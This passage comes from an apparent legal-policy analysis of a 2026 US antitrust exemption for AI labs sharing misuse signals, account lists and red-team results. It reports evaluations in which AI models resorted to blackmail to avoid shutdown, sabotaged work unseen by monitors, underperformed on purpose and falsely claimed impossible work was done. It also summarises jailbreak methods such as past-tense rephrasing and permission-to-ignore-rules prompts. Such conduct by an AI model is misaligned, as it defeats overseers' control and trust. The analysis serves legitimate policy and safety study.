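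Misuse is even harder to detect in biology. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One researcher used Claude to help plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals, which could provide early warning of a pandemic or help someone cause one. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its case studies meant any harm.

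The bill doesn't require Lab A to prove that they did. A covered risk is only a potential, so an account can be relevant if its requests could lead to substantial help with a weapon, whatever its owner wants. The potential can also be greater at the company receiving the signal. Anthropic's safeguards confined the bird flu researcher to weak models, which Anthropic thinks gave little more than clerical help. The same requests might have produced much more help from a rival's stronger and less guarded model.

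Lab A still has to prove its own purpose, which may be hard for a team that investigates every kind of abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, covers both romance scams and Chinese influence operations.

If a lab waited until it was certain, its signal would often come too late to be useful. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The operator of the virologists' platform was back within days of a ban. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that more autonomous attacks are leaving defenders less time to respond. Just as the bill should protect a good-faith test of how far a jailbreak reaches, it should protect a signal sent on reasonable suspicion of a covered risk, if Lab A says what it saw and how sure it is.

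In the example exchange, this standard should protect Lab A for sharing the four accounts that asked about pathogens. Protection is more doubtful for the 56 accounts that Lab A knows only for scams. Lab A could argue that their owners all have a jailbreak that unlocks weapons help, and that Lab B might have seen them use it for that. This is a fair argument if that was Lab A's real reason for including them. But Lab A could have removed those accounts from the exchange in a minute, and a plaintiff would say that it kept them to stop scams. A cautious lawyer would advise Lab A to send only the four names and ask separately whether Lab B had seen the jailbreak elsewhere.

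### When a shared list becomes a boycott

A list of suspects that only informs other labs does little harm to competition. The danger to competition arises if the labs agree, openly or tacitly, to ban anyone whom one of them bans, which would be a joint refusal to deal, or group boycott. The bill's exemption covers exchanging information, not boycotts. An agreement to shut out the four accounts that asked about pathogens would therefore fall outside the exemption, as would one to shut out the 56 scammers.

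The labs might be able to use the exemption for agreements that limit the "use" of AI, since the boycott clause in the U.S. Senate text doesn't cover those agreements. Refusing to serve named people arguably limits use, so the labs could send the Justice Department a notice and then agree to ban the four accounts, but they couldn't do this for the scammers.

Without an exemption, a joint ban wouldn't necessarily be illegal. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court said that courts had generally limited the per se rule to boycotts in which firms with market power try to stop suppliers or customers from dealing with a competitor. Labs that ban scammers have no such aim, and a proven scammer would make a poor plaintiff. The greater legal risk is in banning a customer that is also a rival, such as a start-up that uses Lab A's model to sell a coding assistant that competes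 with Lab A's own. If Lab A put the start-up on a shared list of suspects and the other leading labs cut it off, Lab A would lose a competitor.

The usual reply is that each company can decide alone what to do with a signal. *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) supports this. Cement makers had told one another about contractors who ordered more cement than their projects needed, and had exchanged lists of customers who paid late. The Supreme Court found no violation. It saw nothing unlawful in sharing information that helped prevent fraud, and no evidence that the companies had agreed on how to treat anyone on the lists.

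The reply holds as long as the labs really decide separately. Lab B checked the 60 accounts against its own records and closed the nine it found, and those records should show why. If Lab B had instead set its systems to close every account Lab A listed, and Lab A had done the same for Lab B's list, a court could easily infer an agreement. Lab A can ask Lab B whether an account's user also sought help with pathogens there, since that is part of the investigation, but it should not recommend a ban or ask whether Lab B imposed one.

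Customers are also better protected from one lab's mistakes when each lab decides separately whom to ban. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically on the basis of Clio's clusters alone, because the clusters would include some innocent users. If several labs automatically enforced a shared list, a mistaken entry would get a customer banned by all of them. A business whose API key had been stolen could lose access to every leading model within an hour. It could then claim for lost income, and it would have good evidence that the labs had acted together.

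## Shared red-teaming results

A rival can learn more about a lab's product from shared red-team results than from a shared jailbreak, classifier or list of suspect accounts. The results also fit poorly under the 2026 bill's exemption, which is limited to catastrophic risk, because testers usually look for many kinds of harm in one campaign.

### What a red-team exercise produces

Testers begin with a test set, the requests or scenarios they will try on the model. For part of a joint evaluation with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) took 60 prohibited questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, such as translating it or giving the model permission to ignore its rules. A rival can easily reuse those 1,200 or so prompts, but they stop being a useful test if a developer trains a model on them, since the model may then pass without being any safer.

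The main result is usually a success rate. OpenAI had an automatic grader score each answer for badness, then averaged (1 − badness) over the worst tenth of the attempts, so that many good answers couldn't offset a few terrible ones.

A null result, in which every attack fails, means little without the number of attempts. If all n attempts fail, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true success rate p is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is 14 percent after 20 attempts and 0.3 percent after 1,000.

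Transcripts let the recipient check the grading. In one of OpenAI's tests, a landlord who despises children, old people and disabled people asks what to tell prospective tenants while following anti-discrimination law. Claude Sonnet 4 refused and passed, but Claude Opus 4 explained how to screen tenants lawfully and was marked as failing. After reading many such transcripts, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's own reasoning models on this test.

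In weapons tests, a biologist or chemist also has to judge whether an answer would have helped an attacker. A rival without such experts may value that judgment more than the transcript. Testers may also recommend fixes, though often they only suggest where to look.

One red-teaming campaign covers many harms because the testers, tools and access are the same for all of them. OpenAI's 60 questions included how to promote racism and how to fool a restaurant inspector. System cards, the safety reports that labs publish with new models, are just as broad. Anthropic's card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers child safety, political bias, malicious coding and biological weapons.

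### The joint evaluation of 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of their external filters for the tests, and they published the results together on 27 August.

OpenAI tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in four areas. Both models scored a perfect 1.000 on guarding a hidden password, and they slightly outperformed OpenAI's o3 at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weakest against harmful questions rephrased in the past tense, as if the user were asking about history. Without web access, they refused to answer as many as 70 percent of factual questions. o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more errors.

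The fourth area was scheming, in which a model takes a forbidden action or lies about it afterwards. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, a testing organization, on 13 scenarios that gave a model a reason to cheat, and ran each scenario 100 times. In one, the model had to rewrite a test script when its research funding depended on a low score. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least. Some observed rates were zero, but with 100 runs the true rate could still be almost 3 percent.

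Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, automated agents held thousands of conversations with the models, and researchers also built scenarios by hand. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks much more readily than o3 or the Claude models did, often after little more than a direct request. All the models would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if a scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

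OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its own research priorities, and that it valued the less conventional scenarios, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic learned that its models refused too many factual questions and that reasoning sometimes made them easier to jailbreak. Neither set of scores is a fair ranking of the models. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models, while most of Anthropic's tests used a setup that may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models.

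Felstead sees the restriction to public models as a possible shortcoming. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August, so by publication day its customers were already moving to a model Anthropic had not tested in the exercise.

### Later attempts

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, as reported in The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* reports that the companies dropped the deal at the contracting stage for unknown reasons.

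In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company saw no need for an antitrust exemption to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*. The three companies hope to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Common tests from such a body would make red-teaming results easier to compare.

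Government researchers take part in some of this work. A researcher from the UK AI Security Institute worked on *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which describes frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, coaching whistleblowers and mislabeling. The study therefore includes both sabotage, which may be a covered risk, and fraud, which is not. The bill would not protect a lab that sent such results to the UK institute, because the 2015 Act's definition of a non-Federal entity excludes foreign governments. The lab would rarely need that protection, since the institute doesn't compete with it.

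### Which tests the bill covers

As with the investigation of a jailbreak, a test for a covered risk can qualify even if it finds nothing. Applied to the 2025 exercise, the U.S. Senate text gives roughly these results:

| Test | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail to avoid shutdown | Covered | The model resists the people entitled to turn it off |
| Sabotage that a monitor might miss | Covered | The model evades oversight |
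| Failing a capability test on purpose | Covered | Evaluators can't tell what the model can do |
| Help with drugs, bioweapons and terrorist attacks | Mixed | Bioweapons are covered, drugs and ordinary explosives are not |
| Disguised prohibited questions | Mixed | One method reaches many subjects |
| Lying about finished work | Doubtful | It may deprive a user of oversight |
| Whistleblowing | Doubtful | The model acts without permission, but its operator can still stop it |
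| Sycophancy | Usually uncovered | The harm is to the user's judgment or health |
| Invented facts | Uncovered | No listed risk is involved |

The doubtful cases depend on the bill's item about loss of oversight. That item extends to evaluators, auditors and even users, and it mentions deceptive and evasive activity, but it applies only if the loss is substantial.

In one scheming test, o3 had to sort a million numbers in under a millisecond. It recognized that this was impossible but claimed to have done it. A plaintiff would call that an ordinary product defect, like a calculator that gives wrong answers. The lab could reply that people can't supervise a model if they can't trust its account of its own work. That reply is stronger for a test that measures deception across many tasks than for a single false claim. It should probably succeed for the broader test, because the bill defines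 a covered risk as a potential for harm.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user too readily. Anthropic found models endorsing the delusions of simulated users, which could seriously harm a real person but doesn't weaken anyone's control over the model. The exemption might treat sycophancy toward evaluators differently, because a model that told safety testers whatever they hoped to hear about its behavior would undermine their ability to evaluate it. A lab that wanted protection for a sycophancy test would need to have designed it to check whether the model misleads evaluators in this way.

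Whistleblowing is harder to classify. A model that emails the police about its operator's crimes has acted on its own, but a single email doesn't substantially reduce the operator's ability to shut it down. If the model first disabled a restriction on sending email, the exemption would probably cover the test.

The 2025 exercise as a whole would have failed the exclusive purpose test because the hallucination tests alone were more than an insubstantial part of it. The companies went ahead without an exemption. Their antitrust risk was probably small because they tested products already on sale and published what they found.

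### What a rival could learn

The risk grows if labs test each other's models before release, when a warning would be most useful. Elon Musk proposed in July 2026 that leading companies do this, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. The reviewers would learn what a competitor's next model can do and, from the date of the request, roughly when it will go on sale. Their employer could then hurry its own launch or, if the rival's model is weak or late, compete less hard, which is the greater antitrust concern.

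Lab A can leave its release schedule out of a jailbreak report, but sharing a pre-release test reveals that a release is coming. The bill's forbidden-conduct clause doesn't list competitive plans, so Lab A wouldn't automatically lose its exemption by sharing a launch date. It would still have to show that sharing the date served a covered purpose, such as giving Lab B a deadline for a weapons test.

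Labs can also use results to advertise against each other. VentureBeat presented the 2025 evaluation as a way to help businesses choose between models. An OpenAI salesperson could have quoted the 70 percent refusal rate against Anthropic, and an Anthropic salesperson could have quoted the help with bioweapons against OpenAI. Labs that exchange private results will want some assurance that the results won't be used this way. Ordinary confidentiality is easy to defend, but a promise never to criticize each other's safety record would suppress competition on safety, and the exemption for exchanging information does not mention such promises. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court required a fuller look at a professional body's advertising restrictions before condemning them, so a court would probably weigh the promise's effects.

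Ehsan raises two other deterrents. A tester with access to a model can use its answers for distillation, which explains the promise in the abandoned deal not to keep data. A rival's written warning could also become evidence against a lab that releases the model anyway. Musk said the liability "would be enormous". An antitrust exemption wouldn't reduce that liability, because people injured by a product sue under other laws.

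Even testing public models depends on goodwill between competitors. Soon after the 2025 exercise, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

### Sharing only the weapons chapters

A lab could try to solve both its legal and commercial problems by sending only the chapters on covered risks. In the example exchange, Lab A would send Lab B the 20 conversations about weapons and keep the 180 about fraud. This would take little effort and give a plaintiff much less to cite.

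Suppose Lab A's model gave substantial help in five of the 20 weapons conversations, or 25 percent. If it helped at the same rate in the fraud conversations, 45 of 180, the likely cause is a general weakness in refusal. If it helped in only two of the 180, about 1 percent, something is wrong with its weapons safeguards specifically. Lab B would need different repairs in each case, but the weapons chapter would be identical in both. With only 20 conversations, the true weapons rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent.

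The 2025 evaluation shows why sabotage scores need a baseline for general skill. Claude models succeeded at subtle sabotage more often than OpenAI's models did, which on its own suggests that they were better at evading oversight. Anthropic's researchers attributed the difference mainly to Claude's greater general skill at long tasks. After they allowed for that skill, o4-mini looked relatively effective at sabotage. A report with only the sabotage scores would have directed attention to the wrong model, but including the baseline would mean sharing information about general skill, which is what competitors sell.

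Cutting ordinary-harm chapters can also remove attack methods and evidence of grading errors. OpenAI illustrated the past-tense trick with questions about racism and restaurant hygiene, and the landlord's question exposed a fault in the grader used for every subject. If Lab A cut those chapters, Lab B might never try the trick with questions about nerve agents, or might trust a weapons score from a faulty grader.

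Other industries often redact reports. The European Medicines Agency publishes clinical reports after drug companies black out trade secrets, and merging companies let a small "clean team" read sensitive files and pass on only what others need. These are good precedents for removing customer names, launch dates and model details, but weaker ones for removing whole chapters. The medicines regulator sees the full report before the public sees the redacted one, and it would not accept a report that left out the trial's control group.

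Lab A could improve on cutting the results by subject by sending the weapons transcripts, a description of every method that worked, any grading faults, and one line giving the fraud rate and the number of attempts. Since "analyzing" a covered risk is a protected purpose, a fraud figure that Lab B needs to interpret the weapons figure should count as part of that analysis. That argument would be much harder to make for 180 fraud transcripts. Without those transcripts, Lab B would still understand the weapons result, but it would have to find most of its own weaknesses to fraud.

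## What happens to sharing that the exemption leaves out

A cautious lawyer would advise Lab A to hold back most of the example exchange, because most of it concerns fraud and other ordinary harms. Lab A could probably send that part lawfully, since falling outside an exemption doesn't make an exchange illegal. But it might still hold it back, and Lab B could then get less help against fraud than it would have without the bill.

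### How a narrow exemption could backfire

The argument that a catastrophic-only exemption would weaken protection against ordinary harm has four steps:

1. Companies avoid sharing when they are unsure that it is legal.
2. Once Congress exempts some sharing, the rest looks riskier by contrast.
3. Much safety material concerns both covered risks and ordinary harms, and is hard to split.
4. Company lawyers therefore approve less of the sharing that would reduce ordinary harm.

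Legal uncertainty doesn't deter all sharing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks without an exemption, and Anthropic told other companies about the dating apps using their models. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Just Security calls antitrust fears a central factor in companies' reluctance to share, but says competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit how far the leading companies will cooperate.

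The contrast between exempt and non-exempt sharing could matter in court or in legal advice. A plaintiff could argue that Congress considered AI safety sharing, protected only the part about six risks, and deliberately left the rest exposed. Judges sometimes infer that a statute listing some things excludes others. But here that inference would establish only that sharing information about fraud has no exemption, which nobody disputes. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the sharing unreasonably restrained trade.

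The effect on lawyers is more plausible. If an engineer asks to send a rival two reports, the lawyer may approve one that afternoon because a statute covers it, and leave the other until next week because it needs an analysis of markets and competitive effects. Some evidence suggests this effect is weak. The 2015 Act protected only cybersecurity sharing, but technology companies later started exchanging signals about child abuse and jailbreaks without similar protection. They might have started sooner if the Act had covered those signals too.

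Some material, such as a list of accounts, is easy to split, but companies have good reasons to prefer general safeguards. In April 2026 testimony to the Senate, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) recommended that efforts against distillation focus on measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and monitoring for misuse. The advice is sensible, but a company that followed it and recorded its reasons would create evidence of a second purpose.

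Even if all of this is true, an exemption could still increase protection against ordinary harm, because a rival that receives more reports of universal jailbreaks will also block more scams. Suppose Lab A's engineers want to send 100 reports a year: 20 only on weapons, 30 on both weapons and fraud, and 50 only on fraud. If its lawyers currently approve 40 percent of each kind, Lab B gets 32 reports that help against fraud. Suppose Congress then passes the exemption, and the lawyers approve only 30 percent of the fraud-only reports. If they now approve 70 percent of the mixed reports, Lab B gets 36 such reports, but if they still approve 40 percent, it gets only 27. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the result depends on lawyers' treatment of mixed reports, and the bill's exclusive purpose test gives lawyers reason to be cautious.

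### A fraud-only report under the rule of reason

Suppose Lab A sends Lab B a report on a jailbreak that produces only fake invoices. The report contains no prices, customer names or release plans, and Lab B repairs its model. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to this exchange.

A plaintiff would have to show that the exchange substantially harmed competition, for example by raising the price or lowering the quality of chatbot subscriptions. That would be very difficult. Even if Lab B made a clumsy repair that also blocked some honest bookkeeping, it would have chosen that repair itself and could lose customers to Lab A over it. The Supreme Court held in *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977) that a private plaintiff also needs an injury of the kind antitrust law exists to prevent, so a scammer's loss of access to fake invoices would not qualify.

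If the case got further, Lab A could argue that the report improved a competing product. A less restrictive way to tell Lab B about the flaw would also be hard to find. Lab A should win, though perhaps only after paying large legal fees.

The risk would rise sharply if the labs also agreed to turn off invoice writing for new customers until the spring. Honest small businesses would lose a useful feature from both products, and neither lab could win them over by restoring it sooner. The labs would then have to justify restricting competition, and their real reason would be safety.

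### Why safety is a weak defense

The main obstacle to a safety defense is *Professional Engineers*, the 1978 case about an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. Under the society's code of ethics, a client had to choose an engineer by reputation and experience before the two could discuss a fee.

The society's safety argument had some merit, since a client often can't tell whether a bridge design is safe. But the trial court rejected the defense without deciding whether competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court agreed that the trial court didn't have to decide that. In passing the Sherman Act, Congress had already judged that competition produces better goods and services. The society was asking the courts to overrule that judgment for one profession, which the Supreme Court called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

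The Court applied the same reasoning in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, partly because they thought insurers would use them to make bad decisions about treatment. The Court held that the dentists could not withhold information from customers on the ground that the customers would use it unwisely.

Two labs could still defend a common way of reporting fraud rates by showing that it helps businesses compare chatbots. They could not argue in their defense that competition would force them to supply a dangerous feature that customers want.

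*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more charitable toward a monitored pause in AI development because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. Fraud victims are often outsiders too, but fraud is familiar in many industries, so a court would have less reason to make an exception for it. An agreement to restrict products in order to reduce ordinary harm would therefore have neither the bill's protection nor a good safety defense. A simple exchange of information about the same harm would also lack the bill's protection, but would seldom need a safety defense.

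### Evidence that antitrust fears deter sharing

In 2014, the agencies found that lawyers' warnings had made some companies hesitate to share information about cyberattacks. This is the best official evidence, but it doesn't measure how much sharing companies gave up. The recent uncertainty over the 2015 Act's renewal seems to have changed little, judging by Michael Daniel's account. Companies that already have contracts and working relationships may not be easily discouraged from sharing.

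For AI, much of the evidence is self-reported by companies and their advisers. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI predicted, in a passage quoted by Just Security, that without guidance or a safe harbor (a rule that protects specified conduct), company lawyers would be unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary employees of rival labs. The Forum's members signed their sharing agreement the following year without a safe harbor. But a formal channel between six companies differs from letting an engineer call a counterpart at a rival, so the prediction may have been partly right.

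Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave the most specific account at a House hearing on 4 June 2026. He said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) had reported in April that the three companies were already sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation.

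The two accounts are compatible, because the companies were willing to exchange information about an attack but were more nervous about planning a joint response. The legal risk increases at roughly that point, so their lawyers may have judged it quite well. Meserole's account supports the claim that antitrust law deters some cooperation. But it offers little direct evidence about fraud or harassment, because it concerns distillation by a covered nation, which is a risk the bill covers.

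On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint relied largely on public statements made on 12 September. That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of the other three companies' AI work publicly agreed with him.

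The suit may well be weak. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required complaints to include facts that suggest an actual agreement, and publicly agreeing with an essay might not be enough. But the suit shows how quickly private plaintiffs can act. It also cites a July statement signed by senior employees of several labs about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A company lawyer who read the complaint might reasonably tell staff to stop signing statements with people at rival labs.

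The lawsuit is much less worrying as evidence about ordinary safety sharing. It concerns an alleged limit on what the companies would develop, which is close to a classic antitrust violation. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. Forum members had already been exchanging jailbreaks for months when the plaintiffs sued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also replied to Amodei that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start giving one another safety assurances.

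Companies already share some information about ordinary harm without an antitrust exemption, and the best example is child protection. In November 2023 an industry group called the Tech Coalition announced Lantern, a program for exchanging signals about people who sexually exploit children. The first participants included Discord, Google, Meta, Roblox and Snap, several of which compete for the same users and advertisers. The signals include email addresses, usernames, keywords and hashes of known abuse images, and each company checks a signal against its own rules before acting on it.

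Lantern shows that lawyers at large companies will approve the exchange of sensitive signals about an ordinary harm, but child abuse is an unusually easy case. US law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and few customers would object to companies cooperating to remove it. Lawyers may be more cautious about sexual content between adults or information about drugs, which some companies block and other companies' customers want. Lantern is also a standing program with legal agreements, so it provides little evidence about whether a small lab would let an engineer send a warning the same day.

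### The case against any exemption

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. The business lobby had asked a politically mixed group how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition, and that the agencies lack the expertise to do so anyway.

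The worry about false safety claims has some historical support. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving competing plastic pipe. They won by 394 votes to 390. A jury found that they had violated antitrust law, and the Supreme Court refused to treat their campaign as protected lobbying of government. Some of the concerns about plastic pipe may have been sincere, which makes such cases difficult.

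The Chamber asked its experts about slowing products down and did not publish a count of their answers. An expert who opposes antitrust immunity for companies that jointly delay a product might accept it for companies that share a jailbreak report. The 2026 bill protects both, so opponents have reason to judge it by its protection of joint delays, which is the riskier part.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), a Washington Monthly article, calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also suspicious of the request, though he was careful to call this his personal opinion. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports his concern that AI companies want both an exemption and regulations that would keep out new competitors.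 Together, these could let the largest companies help write expensive rules and then agree among themselves how to compete under them.

President Trump has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, wants Congress to regulate AI instead, and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)).

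These objections are strongest against agreements to slow down, and weaker against sharing a jailbreak report when each lab remains free to decide what to do. They also give supporters of a narrow bill a reasonable argument for leaving out ordinary harms, because terms such as "harassment" and "harmful content" are harder to define than "nerve agent". Including them would make it easier for companies to present a commercial agreement as a safety measure.

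The administration has criticized the industry's request for a broad exemption, but it supports some coordination. In April the White House promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. Ferguson also voted in 2024 against withdrawing the government's general guidelines on collaborations between competitors. Guidance may therefore be easier to obtain than an exemption.

### Guidance from the agencies

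On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into whether to replace the guidelines they had withdrawn. RAND, the Law Reform Institute and several others asked the agencies to address AI security. In August, Just Security reported that they had issued no guidance on the subject. Experts in the Chamber's survey were still calling for guidance in mid-November, and the agencies had apparently not issued new guidelines by early December.

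The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity sharing remains in force and may be useful for some misuse signals, since its examples include network addresses. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, argues in its comments to the agencies that the statement doesn't adequately cover information such as jailbreaks. It wants safe harbors for both AI security and AI safety, including problems such as hallucinations, which the 2026 bill omits. These safe harbors would exclude agreements on prices, output or customers, and exchanges of competitively sensitive information that the collaboration doesn't need.

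Guidance like this could help Lab A with its fraud report. The agencies could say they do not expect to challenge an exchange of jailbreaks, classifiers or red-team methods if it contains no prices or release plans and each company decides separately how to respond. They would not need to distinguish bioweapons from scams, because the competitive risk of sending a technical report depends little on which harm it prevents. They could revise the guidance as the technology changed, without waiting for Congress.

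A company with an unusual plan can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both procedures often take months, and one of the Chamber's respondents asked for "prompt (!) responses". Months is much too long to wait during a live jailbreak, but might be acceptable for a permanent program for sharing fraud signals.

A permanent program might also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for qualifying joint research and can limit a plaintiff to actual damages instead of treble damages. The Act isn't restricted to catastrophic harm, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. According to Just Security, its notification process is also unsuitable for most fast-moving AI work because it depends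 on formal contracts.

Guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who brought the September class action. A judge might find it persuasive but could disagree with it, and a later administration could withdraw it, as happened to the 2000 guidelines. Guidance may be enough to reassure a company about sharing a fraud-only report, which would probably survive a lawsuit anyway, but probably not about joining an agreement to withhold a product.

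### A no-inference clause

Congress can reduce the contrast between exempt and non-exempt sharing by adding a sentence that tells courts not to draw conclusions from the exemption's limits. It might read: "Nothing in this Act creates an inference that conduct outside the exemption violates the antitrust laws." Congress often puts similar clauses in tax statutes so that a new rule for one transaction doesn't affect how courts treat others.

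If Lab A were sued over its fraud report, it could cite this clause to rebut the argument that Congress had deliberately left fraud sharing open to antitrust claims. Company lawyers could also cite it when an engineer asked why the bill protected one report but not another. They would still have to analyze the fraud report under ordinary antitrust law, but they could start from the same position as before the bill.

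The clause could be more useful for mixed material if Congress also specified that losing the exemption defense is not evidence of a violation. If Lab A claimed the exemption for its whole package and the court found that stopping scams was a substantial second purpose, a plaintiff might otherwise present the failed defense as a sign that Lab A had something to hide. The plaintiff could still use the underlying messages, including the one saying that the fix "should help with scams as well", but wanting to stop scams does not suggest collusion.

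A no-inference clause would not give Lab A immunity, shorten a lawsuit or reduce the damages if it lost. It also would not weaken *Professional Engineers*, so two labs that agreed to withhold a feature because of fraud would face the same legal risk as before. And it would not make a busy lawyer review the fraud report as quickly as the weapons report. If Congress wants companies to send both reports in a single message, it has to change the purpose test itself.

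## Purpose tests and limits on what recipients may do

A purpose test makes legal protection depend on why a company acted. The 2026 bill uses the strictest of four tests that Congress could plausibly choose:

| Test | What the company must show about its reasons |
|---|---|
| Exclusive purpose | Dealing with a covered risk was the only reason, apart from an insubstantial part |
| Primary purpose | Dealing with a covered risk was the main reason |
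| Significant purpose | Dealing with a covered risk was an important reason, even if another mattered more |
| Any genuine purpose | Dealing with a covered risk was a real reason, however small |

Suppose someone could weigh Lab A's reasons for sending a report. If concern about weapons made up 60 percent of them and concern about fraud 40 percent, Lab A would fail the exclusive test and pass the other three. If concern about weapons made up 30 percent, Lab A would also fail the primary test. If it made up 2 percent, Lab A would pass only the test of any genuine purpose.

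No court can weigh reasons like this, so judges rely on what people wrote at the time, what they sent, and what they would otherwise have done. In the example exchange, Lab A's head of safety would not have contacted a competitor about fraud alone but presumably would have about weapons alone, so the weapons risk is enough to explain her decision. A company that would have sent the report for either reason alone is a harder case, because it had two purposes and there may be no fact about which was the main one.

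### How "exclusive" entered the bill

The Law Reform Institute's draft of 30 May 2025, which Felstead quotes, protected sharing "for the purpose of preventing, investigating, or mitigating a frontier model risk". It did not specify what would happen if a company also had another purpose. The 2015 Act does not specify this either. Its antitrust exemption covers exchanges that companies make "for cybersecurity purposes" and "in order to assist with" a threat.

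All three versions from 2026 require an exclusive purpose but allow an insubstantial part to serve other purposes. They differ on what this is a part of: "the use of the information or assistance" in the June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives, the information or assistance itself in the 13 July draft in the Congressional Record (2026), and "the relevant action" in the U.S. Senate bill of 23 July.

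The drafters probably made the last change because the bill protects the agreement to delay, while the earlier drafts protected exchanges of information about coordinating a delay. An agreement isn't information, so they needed a broader word. But the new definition also applies to ordinary exchanges of information and changes the result for some of them.

Suppose Lab A sends Lab B a report on a universal jailbreak solely because it fears the jailbreak could help someone make nerve agents. Lab B already has a good filter for nerve agent questions, so it uses the report almost entirely to stop fake invoices. Under the June text, Lab A could lose its exemption because Lab B used the report mostly for another purpose. Under the July bill, Lab A is exempt because its action was sending the report, and it did that for only one purpose.

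Conversely, if Lab A sends a pathogen filter mainly to get Lab B's scam detector in return, and Lab B uses the filter only on pathogens, the exchange fits the June definition but not the July one.

The July wording is fairer to senders, who know their own reasons but can't control a rival's engineers. It is also harder to apply, because proving Lab A's reasons may depend on what several people remember, while Lab B's records can show how it used a file.

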